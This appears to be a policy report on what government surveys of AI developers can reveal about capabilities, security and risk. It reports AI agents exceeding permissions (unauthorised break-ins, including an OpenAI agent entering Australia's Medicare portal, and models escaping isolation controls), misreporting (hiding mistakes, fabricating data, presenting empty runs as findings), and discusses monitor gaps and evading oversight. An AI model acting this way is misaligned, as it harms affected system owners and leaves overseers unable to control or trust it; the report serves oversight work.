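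Even independent measures can rank models differently. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the overall index with 166 points to 164 for Anthropic's Fable 5.1, while Fable 5.1 led on software engineering, 167 to 164. If officials let companies choose the test, OpenAI and Anthropic could both truthfully report that they were ahead.

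### How old the answers would be

BIS's proposed quarterly timetable would have made the answers out of date. Suppose Fernhill makes a major advance on 1 January, the day after a quarter ends. Its notice for the new quarter is due on 15 April. Even if BIS sends its detailed questions the same day, officials may not get the full account until 15 May, four and a half months after the advance.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November 2026 update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), estimates that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the length of task that the best models can complete would double 1.25 times in four and a half months, growing by a factor of about 2.4. If the best model could do 27-hour tasks on 1 January, the best model would be able to do 64-hour tasks by the time officials read about it in mid-May.

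| When officials learn of an advance | Delay | Growth in task length by then |
|---|---|---|
| A week after it, under an urgent reporting rule | About a quarter of a month | 5% |
| From a quarterly report, if the advance comes at the end of the quarter | 1.5 months | 1.3 times |
| From a quarterly report, on average | 3 months | 1.8 times |
| From a quarterly report, if the advance comes just after a quarter ends | 4.5 months | 2.4 times |
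| From the final report of an ordinary BIS survey | 12 to 18 months | 10 to 32 times |

These numbers depend little on the details of METR's method. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. With a 10% change either way, the time horizon would grow 2.2 to 2.6 times over 4.5 months. But the trend comes from public models, and progress inside a company could be faster or slower.

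Forecasts could remove much of the delay. If Fernhill had described its next model in the previous round, its answers would have reached BIS by 14 November, almost seven weeks before the advance, and officials would have gained about six months. BIS planned to ask about training runs up to six months ahead, but it would also have to ask what the company expected the models to be able to do.

A forecast can be useful without being very accurate. If Fernhill predicted that its model would complete 14-hour tasks and it actually completed 27-hour tasks, officials who believed the forecast would be about one doubling, or 3.6 months, behind. That is a serious mistake, but slightly better than a 4.5-month delay.

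Forecasts do not help with abilities that nobody expected. For those, officials would need something like the one-week reporting rule that the Future of Life Institute proposed.

### Company figures and outside figures

OpenAI, METR and Epoch AI all published results in November 2026 on how well AI does skilled work. The numbers measure different things, so they look inconsistent at first.

OpenAI's November follow-up, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), estimated how often agents completed research tasks from its own staff without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate was 46% in October, up from 23% in March. Success varied greatly with the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing code to run models for users, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks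 but stumble on core software* (2026). A system can therefore meet OpenAI's definition of a research intern and still fail at more than half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

METR gives models self-contained tasks, mostly in software, and pays skilled people to do most of them to find out how long they take. It then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the length of the task, and finds the length at which the chance is 50%, called the model's time horizon. The best public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new tasks with checkable answers. The 50% is an average across tasks, and a model's success rate on individual tasks can be very different. GPT-5's time horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and METR found that on tasks of roughly that length the model always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and had mixed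 results on the rest.

Epoch AI gives models work that its staff do regularly, such as planning experiments and designing charts, and grades the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met that standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index.

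The percentage is the share of requirements that a model met, so a model that scores 65% has still failed the task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the previous round, in which GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models. It gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing, and it then presented the empty runs as a key finding about the models. An automatic grader that only checked whether the experiment had finished might have missed the mistake.

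| | OpenAI | METR | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Research work that staff chose to give to agents | Self-contained tasks, mostly in software | The organisation's own regular work |
| What counts as success | Completing the task without human help | Passing a defined check | Meeting every requirement for an employee |
| Result | 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours | 50% at up to 27 hours | 65% of requirements for GPT-6.2 Astra, 82% for Fable 5.2 |
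| Main weakness | Staff may give agents harder work as the agents improve | Real work is less clearly defined | Few tasks, all from one employer |

OpenAI's agents seem to succeed 50% of the time on tasks of around two or three hours, roughly a tenth of METR's figure. The gap is even larger at an 80% success rate. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares companies' internal results with estimated METR-style time horizons for the same models. The estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam's numbers imply that OpenAI's agents could reliably do only tasks of about 12 minutes.

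This comparison probably exaggerates the gap. Naam estimated the METR-style figures from the models' index scores, and some tasks inside a company may be impossible for anyone. If 15% are impossible, a model must complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. But part of the gap is real. METR had already found that agents do much worse when people judge the whole result than when a computer checks it. It had also found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to use a computer by sight (METR, 2026).

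METR found similar evidence with its new tasks. It asked models to design tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Officials should use METR's figures to judge how fast AI is improving, and company data to judge how much of the companies' research AI can do now. For dangerous abilities, though, METR's tasks may be the better guide. Breaking into a computer is a fairly self-contained task with an obvious test of success, so officials shouldn't be reassured when a model is poor at work that is harder to judge, such as designing charts.

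### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR also examined Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic shared training metrics, its allocation of computing power and test scores for unreleased models, and let METR interview staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI was responsible for most of the acceleration.

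This differs from what the company's own staff had reported. In an earlier Anthropic survey, cited by Charnock and colleagues, staff said the company's Mythos Preview model made them four times as productive on average. The two figures can both be correct, because a researcher who writes code four times faster may still have to wait for a training run to finish. But an official who received only the staff survey could easily overestimate the pace of progress.

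Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, it is possible to argue that progress was steady except for a sudden jump with one model. Including unreleased internal models makes this much harder to believe. A survey limited to released models would have missed some of the best evidence.

The findings also changed forecasts of when AI will replace a company's human researchers. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the most bullish of them had given a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. After METR's report, all of them expected it in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slowed down. They may be wrong, but the change shows how much outsiders' estimates can depend on information that only companies have.

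Anthropic did not let METR publish most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because publishing it could have helped competitors. A confidential government survey would have an advantage because a company could give officials such evidence without publishing it. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report.

Officials would also have to ask for the figures, not just the company's conclusion. Anthropic's internal threshold for "dramatic" acceleration is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. In a document for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment, read METR's report and thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right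 now*). Anthropic would presumably have answered "not yet" to a survey that asked only whether it had crossed the threshold.

Anthropic and OpenAI both now publish some regular data, but on different subjects. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its computing power. OpenAI reports on agent use, researchers' time, code and experiments. A government could use a survey to make both companies answer the same questions.

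### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity as a common measure. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If it always assigns the correct token a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, and improving to one in three lowers its perplexity to 3. Researchers often report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which in this example falls from 1.39 to 1.10.

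Pachocki wants developers to use perplexity to compare models and set shared safety standards. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI published its own figures even though they could help its competitors. Perplexity has some advantages for a survey because it is a single number, applies to any language model, and captures improvements in training methods that a count of operations would miss.

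Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and publishes Anthropic's own figures. But developers measure loss after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, so it leaves out everything the model gains from reinforcement learning afterwards.

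*Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) summarises Kaplan's article, whose examples show how much this can matter. The scores are on AECI, a capability index that Anthropic uses.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than GPT-4o, o1, or o3, so an official who ranked the four models by loss would have put it first, but it scores 12 points below o3.

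Kaplan also objects that a company can change its loss by adjusting how it trains the model or formats the test, and that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. The second objection is much weaker for a survey, because a company would have little reason to change its training just to report a different number.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress perplexity misses, using models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores still rose about half as fast as scores at the frontier, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov isn't sure that the leading companies' models follow the same pattern, but if they do, officials who tracked only perplexity would miss about half of the progress.

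Perplexity is therefore worth including in an inventory, but only alongside scores for the finished model. Officials would also need to standardise it, because each company currently measures loss with its own code. Outsiders can compare how fast the figures fall but not the figures themselves. A government could send every developer the same newly written text and ask for the loss per character rather than per token, since companies divide text into tokens differently. The text would have to stay secret until the test, or a company could train its model on it.

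### Which questions a survey can answer

Surveys are good at collecting facts that companies already record but much worse at showing the limits of what a model can do. A test score is usually a minimum estimate of a model's ability, since another tester with more time or better tools might get better results from the same model.

| Question | How well a survey answers it | What would settle it |
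|---|---|---|
| Which models exist, and who uses them? | Well, if officials define "model" | Access records and interviews with staff |
| How did a model score on a particular test? | Well, if the company describes the conditions | An outside repeat of the test |
| When will the next model be ready, and how good will it be? | Fairly well for the date, less well for abilities | A comparison of past forecasts with results |
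| How much research does AI do? | Fairly well, with a common definition | Hand-grading of a random sample of tasks |
| What is the most a model can do? | Badly | Tests by several skilled teams, though some doubt would remain |
| How does it behave when it does not suspect a test? | Badly | Records of real use, and more realistic tests |

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR, an outside tester, examine their most capable internal models for a joint assessment in 2026, according to Charnock and colleagues. CAISI could use similar access to check how far officials can trust companies' scores. It could repeat each company's tests for dangerous abilities on one of its unreleased models, using ten times the computing budget, and compare the results. If the scores rose by only a few points, officials could rely more on the companies' answers in the next round, but if the scores doubled,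 officials would know to plan for models considerably more dangerous than the ones companies describe.

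## How well developers' answers show security and risk management

Officials who know what a model can do still need to know who could steal it and how well its developer keeps it under control. The European Commission's requests of August 2026 covered part of this. A full set of questions would concern five subjects:

- model weights: who can read or copy them, and who has to approve a copy
- sites and networks: how the company guards its data centres, and which machines can reach the internet
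- staff: how the company vets people before giving them access, and how soon it withdraws access when they leave
- AI agents: what they can do on the company's computers, and how the company monitors them
- releases: who can stop one, and whether anyone ever has

Agents are on the list because they work on the company's own systems and can do as much damage there as a careless or dishonest employee. Officials should ask whether the monitoring can stop an agent's actions or only reveal them afterwards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) separately describes automated reviews of agents' records after the event and measures that can block an action, such as sandboxes (closed environments for running a model) and reviews of code changes.

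Nearly every company can name somebody with the power to stop a release, so officials would learn more by asking when that person last used it. OpenAI could report a comparable case. According to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company paused staff access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that internal tests had not caught.

### RAND's five security levels

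RAND published five security levels for model weights in 2024. Each level describes the attackers a developer could probably keep out, ranked by the people, time and money they can put into one attack.

| Level | Attackers the developer can probably stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
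| 3 | Criminal gangs and dishonest insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

A scale like this helps officials compare companies that would otherwise all describe their security as strong. It was still in use in December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a Financial Times story in which two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below level 3. Developers at that level can keep out criminals but cannot reliably stop skilled hackers working for a government.

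A company that grades itself might well report level 3 when it is just below that level. Officials should therefore ask who made the assessment and when, and what the company still lacks for the next level. A list of ratings would also need careful protection from spies.

The levels measure only how well a company protects its weights. A developer could reach level 5 and still run agents that break into other people's computers.

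### Having a policy, following it and knowing that it works

A company that says it has a safeguard may mean that it has written a policy, that its staff and systems follow the policy, or that the policy works. Officials need different evidence for each claim.

Anthropic only partly followed its policy of using filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. It first released models with these filters in May 2025. But the filters did not run on its contractors' conversations with the models until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. If a government had asked in January 2026 whether Anthropic used such filters, the company could have truthfully said yes. To discover this gap, officials would have had to ask what share of all conversations went through the filters, with separate figures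 for customers, staff and contractors.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that the models that broke into Hugging Face got past OpenAI's controls for isolating them and also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems. An inspector who visited the week before could have confirmed that the controls were switched on, and would probably have concluded that they were adequate.

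Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that outsiders can verify much of what companies currently say about the risk of losing control of AI. The companies' claims are too general to prove or disprove, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on tests of good behaviour, but they may have trained their models to do well on those tests. Cotra wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, instead of checking the claims companies happen to make.

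This is a serious objection to asking companies whether their models are under control. It is much weaker for questions about theft, because security specialists have decades of experience with access records, locks and simulated attacks.

### A weak question and a strong one

Suppose officials ask Fernhill, the invented developer, "Do you restrict access to model weights to authorised staff?" and Fernhill says yes. A company that had authorised all 900 of its employees would also say yes, so the answer shows only that Fernhill has a rule, or is willing to say on a certified form that it has one.

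Stronger questions require numbers, dates and records in the answer. For example, how many people and automated accounts could copy the full weights of Fernhill's most capable model on 1 October? How many copies did they make in the previous three months, who approved each one, and which log records it? When did testers last try to take a copy without approval, and how far did they get?

Fernhill replies that 62 people and nine automated accounts could copy the weights. They made 14 copies, 13 of which had the two approvals the company requires. In March, hired testers reached the server that stores the weights before the security team noticed them.

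| Part of the answer | What it would prove, if the records confirm it | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 62 people and nine accounts | How many people and accounts a thief could bribe, trick or hack | Whether there is another way in, such as a flaw in the storage software |
| 13 of 14 copies approved | Staff usually follow the rule, but the software lets them break it | Whether anyone made a copy that the log did not record |
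| Testers reached the server | Fernhill stopped these testers, but only at the last moment | Whether better attackers would succeed, and what has changed since March |

Officials could also ask how much data can leave the data centre without special approval. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up a terabyte. If Fernhill's equipment limits outgoing data to 10 gigabytes a day, a thief would need 100 days to send a full copy over the network, which would give the security team a good chance of noticing.

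Fernhill looks worse after the strong question than after the weak one, although its security is the same. If officials punish it for the missing approval, it will probably answer the next survey more vaguely. Officials would do better to require a correction by a fixed date and save penalties for companies that ignore the requirement or conceal the problem.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

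Anthropic already publishes much more about its risks than a survey would normally collect. It issues a risk report every three to six months, and the August 2026 edition is 186 pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Part of the report covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. In February, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "very low". It raised the rating to "low" in August because its models had recently broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

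METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version and called their review "relatively lightweight". They had agreed to do it before Anthropic announced wider access for outside evaluators. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed passages but did neither, and METR changed no conclusions after hearing the company's comments.

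METR's best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, so its agreement is little evidence of how safe a more capable model would be. METR also described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

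Much of Anthropic's argument depends on its claim that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately evade the company's oversight. If that is true, Anthropic would probably have noticed serious misconduct, so the fact that it has seen none is somewhat reassuring. In the report's limitations, the company says it may have underestimated these abilities.

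When a company's monitoring finds nothing wrong, how much that should reassure officials depends heavily on the quality of the monitoring. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that officials think there is a 10% chance that a model is secretly doing something seriously harmful, and the monitoring then finds nothing. If it would catch such behavior 90% of the time, the chance falls to about 1%. If it would catch it only 30% of the time, the chance falls to about 7%.

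Anthropic's internal version of the report contained examples, withheld from the public version, that led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone with only the public version would therefore have been more reassured than METR was by the absence of worse incidents. A government that relies on summaries, as California does, has the same problem. It would do better to demand the full report and a list of what the developer left out of the public version and why.

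Outsiders also need to know when a company has removed information. In its separate assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had removed information and whether any findings depended on what was removed. Officials who publish summaries of survey answers could disclose the same things without revealing secrets.

METR had reached a similar verdict on an earlier Anthropic report. In February the company argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) agreed in May, but thought the report did not prove this, and based its conclusion partly on other evidence, including its own tests. Anthropic had cited a survey of how its staff used the model, which METR criticised for its small sample and the framing of its questions. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing response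 as negative. Officials who receive figures from a staff survey should therefore ask how the questions were worded, how many people were asked and how many replied.

### Changes to monitoring at OpenAI

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) found gaps in the system OpenAI was using in July to monitor its internal agents.

OpenAI has since announced several changes. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* promised more secure research environments and wider monitoring of the reasoning that models write down as they work. In October the company said it was monitoring every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes further measures:

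- frontier training runs have no live internet access
- OpenAI's strongest models continually test the barriers that contain them
- a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt
- staff must review a model before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release

The promise about halting jobs is the easiest to check, because an inspector could order a halt and time it. The promise to monitor every run is less informative, because a monitor can read everything and still miss half of the serious misconduct. OpenAI also limited this promise to its most capable models, although less capable ones can cause incidents too.

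### What the companies found when they looked again

In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. If a government had asked that week how many such incidents there had been, Anthropic could have honestly answered three, although there had been at least four.

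Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while collecting material to share with METR. The transcripts recorded a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, some 3,400 times as many as before. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

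The wider search makes Anthropic's count of four much more credible than its count of three. The search still isn't conclusive, because any transcript the first scan missed never reached the second stage, and Claude judged the conduct of other Claude models. Governments should ask each company how many records it searched, how it searched them and which ones it left out. Otherwise a company that found no incidents because it barely searched will appear safer than Anthropic.

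OpenAI began to publish cases of misbehaviour by its models more systematically on 16 September, when it released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports on the previous six months. The models had tried to hide mistakes, made up data and acted without permission during training or testing, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June. It rated two of the latest four "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

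These reports are useful evidence that OpenAI is willing to publish embarrassing facts, but they don't show how many cases remain undiscovered. The framework is also voluntary, so OpenAI decides what to include. Because of the delays, OpenAI could not have given a complete account of its agents' conduct in a July survey, however candid it was.

### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents that the government later gave to parliament. (Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had initially dated the breach to 18 July.)

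OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after a review that covered billions of agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Agency staff first saw the email about 36 hours later. The news reached the Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after the email was sent.

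The government was not confident it understood what the agent had done until OpenAI gave a technical briefing on 22 September, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). Albanese announced the breach two days later and said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to report it. The government said the agent had not accessed any personal information. Australia's security agencies had not noticed the intrusion.

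OpenAI thus took up to 54 days to find the breach and then at least 29 more to tell Australia. A reporting rule can directly shorten only the delay in telling Australia.

### Would a survey have been faster?

The table applies several deadlines to the Medicare breach, counting from 12 August. It assumes that each rule applied, which is doubtful because New York's law was not yet in force and California's definition of an incident probably excludes a break-in that injured nobody.

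| Rule | Latest date for a report |
|---|---|
| New York: 72 hours | 15 August |
| EU code of practice: five days for a serious cybersecurity breach | 17 August |
| BIS's quarterly survey, July round | About 21 August |
| California: 15 days | 27 August |
| What OpenAI did without a deadline | 10 September |
| BIS's quarterly survey, October round | About 21 November |

The July round of the survey would have been well timed to pick up the breach, but only by luck. If BIS had sent its questions on 22 July, OpenAI's answers would have been due nine days after its security team recorded the breach, and the lawyers completing the form might not have heard about it by then. If OpenAI had found the breach on 22 August instead, it could have waited until November to report it. A duty to report incidents is much more dependable because the deadline runs from the discovery.

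But this gives companies a reason not to search their old records, because the 72 hours don't begin until they discover something. A survey can help by asking what share of agents' runs the company monitors, how soon it reviews them and when it last searched the older ones. If OpenAI had answered such questions in the spring of 2026, officials might have learned that months could pass before anyone noticed a break-in. They could then have asked for faster reviews before the Medicare breach.

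Officials therefore need both incident reports, which record what has gone wrong, and surveys, which can show how likely a company is to notice a problem.

Australia would not necessarily have been informed under either the American or the European rules. A report to regulators in New York or Brussels is of little use to an Australian agency unless someone passes it on, so an incident law should also require the developer to tell the owner of the affected system. The recipient must then be ready to act. Ziosi and colleagues list sorting incident reports by urgency among the choices California needs to make early, and Australia's unread email is a good reason to do so.

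### What requires an inspection or a test

A well-designed survey can establish what a company has committed to and collect facts the company already records, such as the number of people with access to the model weights, the share of agents' runs it monitors and the dates of its last simulated attacks. If a precise answer later turns out to be false, officials can hold the company accountable for it.

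Someone has to look at the records or the site to find out whether staff follow a policy. Besides checking Fernhill's access list, an inspector could test whether former employees' passes still open the doors and try to send 11 gigabytes out of a data centre that supposedly allows only 10. A developer could prepare for an announced visit, so at least some visits should be at short notice.

An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, argues that Europe needs this kind of capacity because the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, such as claims about computing power and test results.

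Only a test attack can show whether a company's precautions would stop a skilled attacker. Hired testers could try to steal a harmless file stored the same way as the weights, and others could instruct an agent to misbehave and see whether the monitoring catches it. A realistic test of RAND's level 4 would require roughly the resources of a level 4 attacker, up to 100 people and $10 million. Testing 15 developers would then cost as much as $150 million, or 15 times CAISI's funding for 2026. Officials could begin with the one or two developers whose models would be most dangerous if stolen. If the testers failed, officials would know only that the defences had held against those testers and their methods that year.
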